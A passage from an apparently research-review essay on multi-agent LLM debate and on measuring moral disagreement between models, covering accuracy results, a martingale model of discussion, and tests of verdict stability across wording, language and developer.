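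The strength of the members mattered more than their variety. Teams of three strong models averaged 93.7%, teams of three middling models 87.0%, and teams of three weak models 75.6%. Teams of mixed strength fell in between. Once the researchers accounted for strength, teams did not gain from including more model families.

Ferreira and colleagues also found two problems that can distort a comparison. First, long debates sometimes filled the model's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once, and left no room for an answer. The benchmark counted the missing answers as mistakes. In one same-model comparison, debate scored 1.84 points below voting, but the gap shrank to 0.06 after the researchers enlarged the window. Second, giving three agents nearly identical personas lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on school mathematics, 4.2 on academic questions and 7.3 on common sense. A mixed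 debate without personas may therefore beat a same-model debate with them even if mixing doesn't improve accuracy.

### Why discussion may leave expected accuracy unchanged

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) offered a theory of why a vote does so well. In its main experiments, five agents running on the same small model answered questions from seven benchmarks. With Qwen2.5 7B, a vote on the agents' opening answers averaged 76.9%, and the best of nine debate set-ups averaged 73.8%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 72.4% and 69.9%. When the simple arithmetic questions are excluded, the two methods tie at about 73% with Qwen, but the vote still leads with Llama.

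In the theory, an agent gives every possible answer a weight, and the probability that it will choose an answer is that answer's share of the total. After each round the agent adds one to the weight of an answer for every agent that gave it. If $\alpha^{(1)}$ is the weight of the correct answer, *S* the total weight and *c* the number of agents out of *N* that have just answered correctly, the new probability of a correct answer is

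$$p_{\text{new}}=\frac{\alpha^{(1)}+c}{S+N}$$

Suppose that five identical agents start with a weight of 6 for the right answer and 4 for the wrong one. Each is right with probability 0.6, so on average three of the five answer correctly. The expected new probability is (6 + 3)/(10 + 5) = 0.6, the same as before. In a particular debate, the probability can rise to 11/15 if all five are right or fall to 6/15 if none is. Mathematicians call a process whose expected next value equals its current value a martingale, like a gambler's money in a fair game.

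A majority vote can be more accurate than a single agent. Five independent agents that are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 68% of the time. If they instead talk until they always give the same answer, and each is still right 60% of the time, the group is also right only 60% of the time. Under these assumptions, all the improvement comes from counting independent answers, and discussion can only make those answers less independent.

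The argument requires that an agent's own probability of being right equals the average among the agents it reads. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states this condition. The condition holds for identical agents at the start but usually fails in a mixed debate. Suppose one agent has weights of 9 and 1 and two others have 5 and 5, so their probabilities of being right are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5. After one round, the same rule gives expected probabilities of 0.84, 0.53 and 0.53. The strong agent gets worse and the weak ones get slightly better, while the average stays at 0.63.

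This average can change if some agents hold their views more firmly. If the strong agent starts with weights of 90 and 10, it is still right with probability 0.9 but hardly changes its view, and the average rises to 0.65. If the two weak agents start with 50 and 50 instead, the average falls to 0.62. Even in this simple model, discussion in a mixed debate can help or harm, depending on whether the firmer agents are also the more accurate ones.

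Real agents can also judge an argument instead of just counting its supporters. Liu and colleagues add a term for this, called private critique. Suppose each of the five identical agents, after reading the others, adds a further weight of 5 based on its own assessment, with 4 of the 5 going to the right answer. The expected probability becomes (6 + 3 + 4)/(10 + 5 + 5) = 0.65. The agents improve because their assessment favours the right answer more strongly (80%) than their previous view did (60%), and they would get worse if it favoured that answer by less than 60%.

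Debate does seem to correct some errors. In Ferreira and colleagues' debates, answers changed from wrong to right in 7.6% of tracked cases and from right to wrong in 4.0%. A strict martingale would not have produced that imbalance. But the gain was no larger than that from additional votes.

### What a stronger or weaker member does

A mixed debate can show a very large improvement when the new member is better than the old ones. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) replaced one of three identical agents with a different model and measured the accuracy of the original model's agents over five rounds. Every agent in the panels below was trying to answer correctly.

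| Original model | New member | Questions | Final accuracy without the new member | Final accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | gpt-oss-120b | Hard mathematics | 41.8% | 71.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | gpt-oss-120b | Hard mathematics | 74.8% | 81.4% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion | School mathematics | 40.1% | 43.7% |

The Llama 70B agents started at about 44% accuracy in both panels. When they debated only each other, they rarely changed an answer, and 89% of their first-round changes ended in a wrong answer, including changes from one wrong answer to another. With gpt-oss-120b present, they changed their answers more than three times as often, and only 35% of the changes ended in a wrong answer. Corrections rose from 1.3% to 27.3% of the cases in which an agent could have changed its answer.

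The Llama agents clearly benefited from what they read. But Nilayam and colleagues do not report the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b alone or compare the debate with an independent vote. If gpt-oss-120b gets 85% of these problems right by itself, the designer should use it without Llama. The experiment shows that an agent can learn from a different model, but not that the mixture is more accurate than its best member.

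Influence can also run the other way. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tested every three-agent combination of GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The agents saw each other's answers and reasons, revised their own over two rounds and then voted. These are the results for the academic multiple-choice questions, in percent. Most have a standard error of two or three percentage points.

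| Roster | Best member alone | Independent vote | Vote after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT | 82.6 | 81.4 | 82.2 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Llama | 82.6 | 82.6 | 81.0 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | 82.6 | 82.8 | 80.8 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Llama | 82.6 | 65.0 | 68.0 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Mistral | 82.6 | 65.8 | 58.8 |
| 1 GPT, 1 Llama, 1 Mistral | 82.6 | 57.8 | 63.4 |
| 3 Llama | 55.6 | 61.6 | 57.8 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 55.6 | 51.8 | 43.6 |
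| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 55.6 | 40.0 | 28.0 |

With one seat for each model, debate was 5.6 points more accurate than the independent vote but 19 points less accurate than GPT-4o-mini alone, so comparing it only with the vote would make it look like a success. With two Llama seats and one Mistral seat, debate lowered accuracy by 8.2 points even though Llama, the stronger model, held the majority. Across all three benchmarks in the study, debate lowered the accuracy of mixed rosters in 15 of 21 cases, though some of the differences are too small to mean much.

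Wynn and colleagues found that agents often gave up correct answers after reading wrong ones, and they suggest that the agents favored agreement over challenging bad reasoning. Li and colleagues classified 100 failed debates by hand and attributed 65% to agents confirming each other's false assumptions. In another 17%, the right answer came up during the debate, but the final step failed to select it. A better rule for choosing the answer might fix some of that 17%, but the 65% would need agents that don't share the false assumption.

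Most of the models in these studies are small, and even GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b are much less capable than the leading models of October 2026. Ferreira and colleagues chose small models because a frontier model answers almost every question in the usual benchmarks correctly, which leaves debate almost nothing to improve. Stronger models may be better at identifying a good argument from another agent, but they may also benefit less from it, and their errors tend to be more alike.

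### What carries over to moral questions

A designer can run same-model debates, have the models vote independently and equalize the compute without knowing the right verdict. These controls show how often mixing models or discussion changed the verdict, but not whether the change was an improvement. Comparison with the best single model is harder to apply to moral debate because it requires agreement on which model judges best.

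That uncertainty is also a reason to mix models. In Li and colleagues' results, a mixture did slightly worse than the best model, but using it didn't require knowing in advance which model was best, and nobody knows which is best at moral judgment. A mixed verdict may not fall between good and bad moral judgment in the same way, though, because a compromise between a right view and a wrong one may also be wrong.

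The martingale argument applies almost unchanged to moral debate, since the calculation uses the correct answer only as a label, which "both at fault" could replace. If the conditions hold, discussion does not change the expected support for that verdict, even as the agents move towards agreement. A final vote of five to none would then be no better evidence than the opening vote of three to two. If critique does move the agents in one direction, a researcher has no answer key to show whether the agents recognised a good argument or share a weakness for a certain kind of argument.

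The evidence on weaker members needs more care when applied to moral debate. A weak model on a benchmark is often wrong, but a model that often disagrees with the others in a moral debate may be confused or may be the only one without their bias. Removing it for lowering agreement would defeat the purpose of mixing. Comprehension is easier to test. In the Disneyland case, for example, the designer can ask each model who had already been there twice, and exclude any model that regularly gets such facts wrong.

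One of Choi and colleagues' seven benchmarks is closer to value judgment than the rest, because models must identify which of two assistant replies people preferred. The best debate set-up did slightly better than voting on this benchmark, scoring 50.7% against 48.7% with Qwen and 54.0% against 49.7% with Llama. But guessing would be right half the time, so these results are very weak evidence about whether debate improves judgments of value.

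A more useful score might be how often a method gives contradictory verdicts when it judges both people's versions of the same conflict. All four controls then work as they do for accuracy, and the best single model is the one with the fewest contradictions. The designer would still have to read the verdicts, because a debate that always ended in "both at fault" would never produce a contradiction.

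## Checking whether the candidate models disagree about morality

Mixing models can cancel only the biases that the models do not share. A designer can check whether the candidate models disagree about moral cases before running any debate, without knowing the correct verdicts.

1. Choose about 200 dilemmas of the kind that the debate will judge. Include many on which people disagree, because almost any two models will agree that it is wrong to rob a neighbour.
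2. Put every dilemma to each model separately, with the settings and instructions of the debate but without any other agent's answer.
3. Ask several times in the same words, then in other words. Paraphrase the story, reverse the order of the possible verdicts, and let the other party tell it.
4. Compare each model's answers with one another and with those of the other models, and correct the agreement for chance.
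5. Compare the spread of the models' verdicts with the spread among people who judged the same dilemmas.

With five models and ten answers per dilemma, this takes 10,000 short answers. Repeating a dilemma shows how much a model's verdict varies at random, and rewording it shows how much the verdict depends on morally irrelevant features of the text. A second model adds a different moral view only if it still differs from the first after the dilemmas are repeated and reworded.

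### When rewording changes more verdicts than replacing the model

Models change some of their verdicts when the question changes even slightly. Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose between two options in 5,728 dilemmas from Reddit advice forums. When the researchers reversed the order of the options, about 7.5% of the choices changed. If two models chose differently in 7% of such dilemmas, they would differ no more than one model differs from itself when the order is reversed.

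Changing the question format can have a larger effect. In *From Stability to Inconsistency*, Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025) used 1,079 dilemmas, each with six possible actions. Each action expressed one of six values: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity or liberty. These values come from moral foundations theory, a psychological account of what people base moral judgments on. The researchers offered the actions one at a time, in pairs, in threes and all together, which makes 42 questions per dilemma. GPT-4o rarely chose the sanctity option when it had alternatives, but agreed with it comparatively often when it was offered alone. Llama 3 70B often chose the authority option from several, but rejected it when it was offered alone.

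This can mislead a designer. Suppose models A and B judge 20 dilemmas in two wordings, one asking whether a person acted wrongly and the other asking whether the action was acceptable.

| What happens across the two wordings | Dilemmas | Disagreements when both models read the same wording |
|---|---|---|
| Both models keep the same verdict | 11 | 0 |
| Both change their verdict in the same direction | 5 | 0 |
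| Only A changes its verdict | 2 | 2 |
| Only B changes its verdict | 1 | 1 |
| The models keep opposite verdicts | 1 | 2 |

Model A changes its verdict between the two wordings on 7 of the 20 dilemmas (35%), and Model B does so on 6 (30%). Given the same wording, the models disagree with each other in only 5 of 40 comparisons (12.5%). Replacing A with B therefore changes fewer verdicts than rewording the question does, and the models differ consistently on only one dilemma. If the designer compared A's answer to one wording with B's answer to the other, the models would disagree in 15 of 40 comparisons (37.5%) and look like a promising mixture.

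Twenty dilemmas are too few for a real test, because the standard error of the 12.5% figure would be about seven percentage points. With 200 dilemmas, it would be a little over two.

With more wordings, one number can express the stable difference. Let $p_{Ai}$ be the share of *n* answers in which model A blames the person in dilemma *i*, and $p_{Bi}$ the same share for B. If each answer uses a wording drawn at random, separately for each model, the stable difference over *N* dilemmas is

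$$D=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\left[(p_{Ai}-p_{Bi})^2-\frac{p_{Ai}(1-p_{Ai})}{n-1}-\frac{p_{Bi}(1-p_{Bi})}{n-1}\right]$$

The two subtracted terms remove the part of the squared difference that comes from random variation. After ten answers each, two identical models that blame the person half of the time would score 0.05 on average without these terms and 0 with them. Two models that always gave opposite verdicts would score 1.

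### Choosing what to compare the agreement with

Two models that usually clear the person telling the story will often agree by chance. If each clears the storyteller in 80% of cases, they would agree by chance in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this. It uses the same formula as the CAPA score, but its expected agreement depends only on how often each model gives each verdict, not on how often the models are right. If the models actually agree in 84% of cases, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

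Kappa counts agreement that comes from a shared tilt as chance, but that tilt may be the bias the designer is looking for. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) tested a recent frontier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on legal opinions. Without a profile of the judge, the model supported the court over the dissent 95% of the time. If a second model had the same tilt and random exceptions, a debate between the two would begin with the same verdict about 90% of the time, yet their kappa would be 0. The designer should therefore report kappa together with how often each model gives each verdict.

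For free text, such as the reasons behind a verdict, the choice of comparison matters even more. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (*Artificial Hivemind*, 2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They tested more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated how similar the embeddings were. The average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Randomly paired answers from the whole pool scored 0.1 to 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues note that this is not a matched baseline for answers to one request.

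In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked for a better baseline than unrelated answers. They compared pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how the researchers identified the ideas, and 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. In the original study, answers to the same request scored above 0.8 two to three times as often. Some convergence therefore remains, but less than a comparison with unrelated answers suggests.

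Neither study compares the models with people. The river metaphor appeared in 80.5% of the answers that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 models, but people have also used it since antiquity. The researchers tried a small online survey of people but dropped it because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers. Anyone who recruits people online to judge moral dilemmas faces the same risk.

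Comparing models with humans can also stop a designer from expecting too much. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, human readers labelled the philosophical tendencies in legal opinions. On the five tendencies where the readers agreed most, they agreed with one another 76% to 81% of the time, and models agreed with them 75% to 79% of the time. Someone who saw only the models' figures might conclude that the models were wrong in at least a fifth of cases, when two people would have differed nearly as often.

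### A common tilt, and differences between developers

When Jotautaitė and colleagues offered all six actions together, models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini families all chose care and fairness most often and rarely chose sanctity or loyalty. The researchers call the resemblance striking, but they had no human answers to the same dilemmas for comparison, and GPT-4o wrote the dilemmas and options and then graded them. They acknowledge that it was hard to make all six options equally attractive. In the final set, 1,068 scenarios represented care well, but only 803 represented sanctity well.

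Models with similar profiles can still disagree on individual cases. If two models each choose care in 40% of the dilemmas but do so independently, they both choose it in only 16%. For a debate, agreement on each case matters more than how often each model favours each value overall.

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) compares moral ratings from 21 models, made by six companies, with existing ratings from a representative sample of Americans. The models rated the behaviour in 116 short scenes from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). On average, they judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than the Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. The largest gap was for loyalty.

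The same ratings also differ by company. In a statistical map of the answers, models from the same company were near one another. OpenAI's models after GPT-3.5 formed a particularly distinct group and gave disloyalty especially low ratings, while models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were closer to the American average. In terms of the earlier formula, the models share a common bias relative to this sample of Americans, plus a bias specific to each company.

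Each scene described a single violation with no conflict between values, so it is unclear how much these differences affect verdicts. A model that rates disloyalty at 1 and another that rates it at 2 may still agree that an employee should report a colleague who steals.

Which value appears to dominate depends on how researchers divide up the options. Chen and colleagues sorted the values behind 5,728 dilemmas into four groups and found that all three models preferred exploration and growth to benevolence and connection. Jotautaitė and colleagues found that models favored care most, but the two results may not conflict, because Chen and colleagues' dilemmas included choices such as whether to move to a city or stay in a small town, where neither option is plainly the caring one. In both studies, models from different developers tended to favor the same values.

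An older study, *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025; first released in 2024), found more variety. Seror asked 39 models five moral questions, such as whether it is acceptable to hide the truth to spare someone's feelings. In each of 161 rounds, the models had to choose from a different restricted set of combined answers. Seror then tested whether a single set of stable preferences could explain each model's choices. Seven models did better on this test than 95% of simulated random answerers, compared with about two expected by luck alone.

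Seror repeatedly mixed random parts of the seven models' answers and sorted the models into types whose choices fit one set of preferences. Any two models fell into the same type in 24% to 48% of the trials, depending on the pair. Gemini 1.5 Flash, Qwen 1.5 110B and Mixtral 8x22B matched most often, while GPT-4 and Llama 3.2 1B matched least. When Seror linked only models that matched in at least 35% of trials, neither Llama model had any links to the others.

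This is evidence that models can differ in moral preferences and not only in noise, though one of the two outliers has just a billion parameters. To interpret the 24%, we would also need to know how often two sets of answers from the same model fall into the same type. All seven models are now obsolete, so the result isn't a reason to add a current Llama model to the roster.

### Models spread their verdicts less widely than people

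People who read the same dilemma often reach different verdicts, and models reproduce only part of that disagreement. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) took 1,618 dilemmas from "Am I the Asshole", with an average of 32 human verdicts each, and simplified the verdicts to acceptable or unacceptable. They asked ten models from six families for the same number of verdicts, then measured the gap between the share of human verdicts that were "acceptable" and the share of model verdicts that were. The average gap was 0.25 for the best single models, all from OpenAI, and 0.22 for a panel that drew its answers from all the models.

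Mixing models therefore brought the spread of verdicts a little closer to the human one, without any debate. But on the most disputed dilemmas, the gap between the panel and people was about 0.30, as it would be if people split evenly and the models split 80 to 20. With those splits, two random people would disagree half of the time, and two random answers from the panel would disagree 32% of the time. Even the best models often gave nearly the same verdict every time, usually "acceptable".

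The models' reasons were also less varied than people's. Russo and colleagues sorted the values mentioned in the explanations into 60 groups. The models' ten most common values accounted for 81.6% of their mentions, while people's ten most common accounted for 35.2% of theirs. Nine values were on both lists. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Because the models mention autonomy so often, every member of a panel may weigh that same consideration, even when the members reach different verdicts.

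*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026), the most recent of these comparisons, concerns law. The researchers asked 26 models from six companies 25 questions about what is legally reasonable, 20 times each. They also surveyed 500 people. About half answered the same questions, and the rest gave the amount they considered ideal instead. The spread of answers differed significantly between people and models on 20 questions. The table shows five of the 25 questions, with spread measured as the median distance from the median answer.

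| Question | Median, people | Median, models | Spread, people | Spread, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a traffic stop (minutes) | 12 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Share of a car maker's profits spent on extra safety (%) | 15 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Chance that a polluting company will pollute again (%) | 50 | 30 | 25 | 10 |
| Wait before a criminal trial (weeks) | 6 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal (days) | 10 | 90 | 8 | 60 |

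On most questions, the models' answers were closer together than the human ones. Where the models leaned the same way, they often favoured the government or companies. On immigrant detention, however, their answers varied far more than the human ones. Because the figures are pooled, a reader can't tell whether different models gave different answers or each model varied from one attempt to the next. A designer should separate these, since only differences between models would justify adding another model.

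*The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers* (Shi and Haupt, 2026) compared seven models, one of them a retrained copy of another, with professional philosophers. Each model received the profiles of 277 philosophers and answered 100 philosophical questions as each philosopher might. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers to a typical question had a variance of 0.062 among the real philosophers and 0.026 to 0.043 among a model's imitations of them. This shows that one model's personas differ less than the real philosophers do, but it doesn't measure how much models from different companies agree.

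The study contains weak evidence that the models disagree. In applied ethics, the typical error in predicting the philosophers' views was 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.39 for GPT-5.1 and 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B, whereas in philosophy of science all three errors were between 0.20 and 0.24. The models probably gave different answers on applied ethics, although part of the gap may come from which questions they answered, since Claude gave a usable answer 36% of the time and Llama 63%.

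These questions come from the PhilPapers Survey of 2020, which records the views of 1,785 philosophers and would suit a direct comparison between models. According to Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views Do AIs Take*, the philosopher David Freeborn has had a variety of models answer the survey as themselves.

### What might cause the convergence

Many researchers attribute the similarities between models to overlapping training text. Patel and colleagues note that developers draw on the same large collections of web pages, use similar model designs and train their models to predict the next word. Jotautaitė and colleagues point to the Western countries where the models were made and the values in their training data, and Seror also suspects the data. None of these studies tested its explanation. DeepSeek's Chinese model prefers growth, which counts against the view that Western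 developers alone are responsible, but a Chinese developer may use much of the same text.

Another possible cause is preference tuning, the stage of training in which a model learns to give the answers that people rate more highly. Shi and Haupt retrained Llama 3.1 8B on 3,434 pairs of opposing positions, in which the preferred one came from a real philosopher. The variance of the model's answers fell from 0.042 to 0.028, and on 15 questions it gave the same answer for all 277 imagined philosophers.

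So preference tuning can make a model's answers narrower, at least with one small model and an unusual set of preferences. Shi and Haupt suggest the model may have had too few examples or learned them too closely. The experiment also doesn't show that tuning makes different models alike. Two companies could tune their models towards opposite defaults, making each model more rigid and the two models more different. The company groups in Kirgis's data fit that possibility, but Kirgis acknowledges that the data can't show when in training the differences arose.

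Models may also resemble one another because developers train them on other models' outputs. Jiang and colleagues mention this as a possible explanation for their results, which gave DeepSeek-V3 a similarity of 0.81 with GPT-4o and 0.82 with a Qwen model. They add that the causes remain unclear because companies keep their training details secret. Researchers could test whether such training affects moral verdicts by taking two identical models, training one on another developer's model's answers about cooking and programming, and checking whether its verdicts moved towards that model's. Neither Jiang and colleagues nor the studies of moral judgment ran such an experiment.

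Some of the apparent convergence may come from the use of GPT models to prepare the studies' materials. GPT-4o wrote dilemmas for Jotautaitė and colleagues and named the values behind each option for Chen and colleagues. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the Reddit posts for Russo and colleagues, who kept only the 7.2% that the model no longer identified as coming from the forum. The rewriting may have removed details that had divided the human readers. A designer can check this by giving the models both the original and rewritten posts.

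### Could the models agree because they are right?

Agreement among models isn't necessarily a fault. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), a study of uniformity in model output, points out that training should make answers more accurate and less toxic, and that both changes reduce the range of likely answers. Good moral judges might agree more than Reddit commenters about moral questions, just as competent doctors agree more than passers-by about a diagnosis. Russo and colleagues also found that models agree most closely with people where people agree with one another, as we would expect if the models recognised the clear cases.

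Models that share a bias would also tend to agree, so agreement may be only weak evidence that they judge soundly. Suppose, with invented figures, that models would agree on a dilemma 90% of the time if they judged soundly and 80% of the time if they shared a bias. Someone who initially considered the two explanations equally likely should raise the probability of sound judgment only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53% after seeing the models agree. Stronger evidence would be a result that is much more probable under one explanation than the other.

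One such result is whether the shared verdict stays the same after a morally irrelevant change, such as having the girlfriend tell the Disneyland story instead of the man. If sound models would pass this test 90% of the time and biased ones 30%, a pass would raise the 53% to 77%.

The verdict should also change when a relevant fact changes. The designer can add that the girlfriend had earned half of the savings, or that the man had promised her the trip. Models that still give the same verdict for the same reason are probably repeating a default. This test only works if people agree that the new fact matters, but that is often easier than agreeing on the verdict. It can catch models that answer "acceptable" to almost everything, which a change of narrator might miss.

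Disagreement among experts is also evidence, though weaker. If professional philosophers are divided on a question but all the models give the same answer, that answer can't be so obvious that any competent judge would reach it. The models may have found the better argument, in which case their reasons should persuade some of the philosophers who disagree. A designer can test this by showing those philosophers the reasons without saying where they came from.

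It also helps to check whether the models might share an answer for reasons other than its merits. Across their 25 questions, Patel and colleagues found that the models' answers were slightly closer to those of people who were white, male, older or more educated. Educated people may know more about the law, but that would not explain why the answers are also closer to men's than to women's. A known legal rule could explain the agreement on some questions without any bias. For example, most models answered 24 hours when asked how much notice a landlord should give.

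Kirgis found that for almost all the companies, larger and more capable models were further from the average American, with more weight on care, fairness and liberty and less on loyalty and authority. This pattern is the hardest to interpret because it might be moral progress or the effect of more thorough tuning towards a company's preferences. If it is progress, the more capable models should also contradict themselves less when questions are reworded and respond better to relevant facts. If they improve on neither, tuning is the more likely explanation.

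## Choosing models by language, country and training method

If all the candidate models give similar verdicts, a designer may look for less similar ones, such as a model from Abu Dhabi, a model trained largely on Chinese text, or a model that has only been pretrained. Such a model usually differs from the others in several ways at once. For example, Alibaba's Qwen comes from a Chinese company, was trained on a lot of Chinese text, and is often questioned in Chinese. Any of these three differences could explain an unusual verdict.

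| To test the effect of | Change | Keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt language | The language of the question | The model and the dilemmas |
| Developer's country | The model, with several developers from each country | The prompt language and the dilemmas |
| Training language | The text from which the model learned | The developer, the model's size and its later tuning |

Prompt language is the easiest factor to vary, but it changes only the question and the instructions, so five copies of GPT that answer in five languages still form a same-model debate. Researchers can rarely isolate the effect of training text, because developers seldom release two models that differ only in the text they were trained on.

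### The developer's country and the language of the question

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) varied both the developer and the prompt language. Without mentioning opinions, they asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. In a new conversation, each model read its own description and rated how favourably the writer saw that person. Claude, for instance, rated its description of Edward Snowden as neutral. The researchers labelled the figures with 61 tags, such as support for the European Union, and averaged the ratings for each tag.

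Ratings varied with both the language of the questions and the model's country of origin. Models gave more pro-China ratings when questioned in Chinese and were more critical of the West when questioned in Russian. Models from Western countries gave relatively high ratings to figures associated with human rights, equality and minorities. Models from Arab countries rated those figures lower and differed most from the other models.

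Models from one country also differed when they answered in the same language. In English, Google's Gemini favoured progressive figures and xAI's Grok favoured figures associated with national sovereignty. The OpenAI and Anthropic models resembled Grok, and Meta's resembled Gemini. In Chinese, Alibaba's Qwen favoured figures linked to sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's model favoured those linked to central planning. Knowing the developer's country is therefore a poor substitute for testing the model.

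Size may explain some of the differences. The two Arab models had 9 and 30 billion parameters, and the European model Teuken, another outlier, had 7 billion, while most of the others had at least 70 billion by published figures or estimates. Buyl and colleagues did remove the worst errors by discarding descriptions that didn't match the person's Wikipedia summary. But they questioned each model only in languages it supports, so the country averages come from different mixtures of languages. Models that praise different politicians may also still reach the same verdict on a couple's holiday.

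### Moral dilemmas in 107 languages

In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) gave models the same dilemmas in different languages. In each dilemma, a self-driving car with failed brakes can save only one of two groups, which differ in age, sex, fitness, social status, number or species. The researchers wrote 460 dilemmas, translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate, and gave them to 19 models with the options in both orders. They compared the models' answers with about 40 million human answers to similar dilemmas.

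Every model's choices varied with the language. Llama 3.1 70B spared animals more often in Georgian and Filipino than in most other languages, and in Hungarian and Kazakh it hardly favoured the fit over the unfit. When the researchers grouped languages by the model's choices, English, Finnish and Chinese fell into one group and Hungarian, Kazakh and Uyghur into another. These groups don't follow familiar cultural regions, so some of the variation may come from the translations or from how the model processes each language.

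Rewording a dilemma within a language also changed some choices. In a further test of two Llama 3 models in 14 languages, two paraphrases of a dilemma produced the same choice 81% of the time. If 19% of verdicts change when a designer translates dilemmas from English into Chinese, the change of language may have had no more effect than rewording the dilemmas in English would.

For most models, Jin and colleagues found no link between how many people speak a language and how closely the model's choices matched theirs. Llama 3.1 70B was closer to human choices in Chinese than in English or Spanish. Prompting a model in someone's language doesn't reliably make it judge as that person would, or make its judgments worse.

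Prompt language can also affect what happens during a debate. Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis (2025), in *Bias in the Mirror*, had two copies of a model argue for and against a statement. A third copy rated its agreement with the statement from −10 to 10 before and after the debate. Most statements came from a political questionnaire. In some debates, the researchers told the copy defending the model's original opinion to argue badly.

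| Model and prompt language | Random variation (standard deviation) | Average shift after a fair debate | Average shift when the original opinion had a weak defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, English | 1.36 | 2.49 | 3.39 |
| GPT-4, Arabic | 1.77 | 1.50 | 2.33 |
| GPT-4, Chinese | 1.32 | 1.69 | 3.91 |
| Mistral Large, English | 1.30 | 1.85 | 4.79 |
| Mistral Large, Chinese | 2.64 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
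| Qwen2 72B, English | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2 72B, Chinese | 0.77 | 0.99 | 1.08 |
| Jais 13B, English | 0.00 | 5.56 | 4.78 |
| Jais 13B, Arabic | 0.00 | 4.66 | 3.80 |

Mistral Large's ratings changed several times as much in English debates as in Chinese ones. Models' ratings did not consistently change less in their main language. Qwen's changed slightly more in Chinese than in English, while those of Jais, which was developed for Arabic, changed slightly less in Arabic. Jais also gave the same rating every time before a debate, but its rating then changed by about five points, so repeating a question does not show whether a model's answer will change when it is given an argument.

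### Whether multilingual training brings in other moral views

In *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025) compared models trained on English with models trained on dozens of languages. For each country and issue, they measured how much more probability a model assigned to a sentence such as "In the United States abortion is always justifiable" than to the same sentence with "never" in place of "always". They compared the scores with two surveys, one covering 55 countries and 19 issues, the other 39 countries and 8 issues.

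A model that captures which issues divide the world should give scores that vary most between countries on the issues where survey answers do. On the smaller survey, the correlation between model and survey variation was 0.62 for the English model GPT-2 Large and 0.61 for the multilingual BLOOM, but with only eight issues, neither result was statistically significant. On the larger survey, the correlation was slightly negative for all five models. The models also understated the differences between countries. On the larger survey, the variance between countries was 0.075 in people's answers and at most 0.021 in any model's scores.

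The largest of these models had 774 million parameters, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. The test also measured what a model associates with each country, whereas a debate depends on the model's own conclusions. A model might describe Egyptian and Swedish opinion accurately and still give the same verdict in both languages.

### A debate between models trained on different languages

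Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, tested whether models with different language training can correct each other. They used about 2,600 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. The models had to decide whether a character's behaviour was acceptable there, with the possible answers yes, no and neither. The seven debaters had 7 to 9 billion parameters:

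- Llama 3 and Gemma 2, trained mainly on English
- EXAONE 3 for English and Korean, and Yi 1.5 and InternLM 2.5 for English and Chinese
- Aya 23 for 23 languages and SeaLLM 3 for 12 East Asian languages

The researchers tried all 21 pairs of models. Each model gave an answer, commented on the other's answer, and then answered again. If the two still disagreed, a larger model, Gemma 2 27B, judged the debate and decided. The researchers gave both debaters and the judge the relevant local custom. They told the debaters it was always accurate, and told the judge to base its decision only on the debate.

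| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One small model, without the custom | 48.6% |
| One small model, with the custom | 66.9% |
| The same after reflecting on its own answer | 68.9% |
| A member of a pair after debate | 71.7% |
| A pair after debate, with the judge settling disagreements | 76.3% |
| The judge model alone, with the custom | 79.2% |

Supplying the custom raised accuracy by 18 points. Debate added about five points, and the judge added almost five more. But in 19 of the 21 pairs, the judge model would have been more accurate answering the questions itself.

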